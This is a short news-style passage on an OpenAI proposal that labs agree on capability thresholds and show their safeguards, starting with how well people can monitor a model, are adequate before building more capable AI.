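OpenAI has since proposed tying the pace to results instead of a fixed number of months. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI hasn't said where the threshold should be or how a company would pass the check, so nobody can yet estimate how much of a lead the safety work would use.
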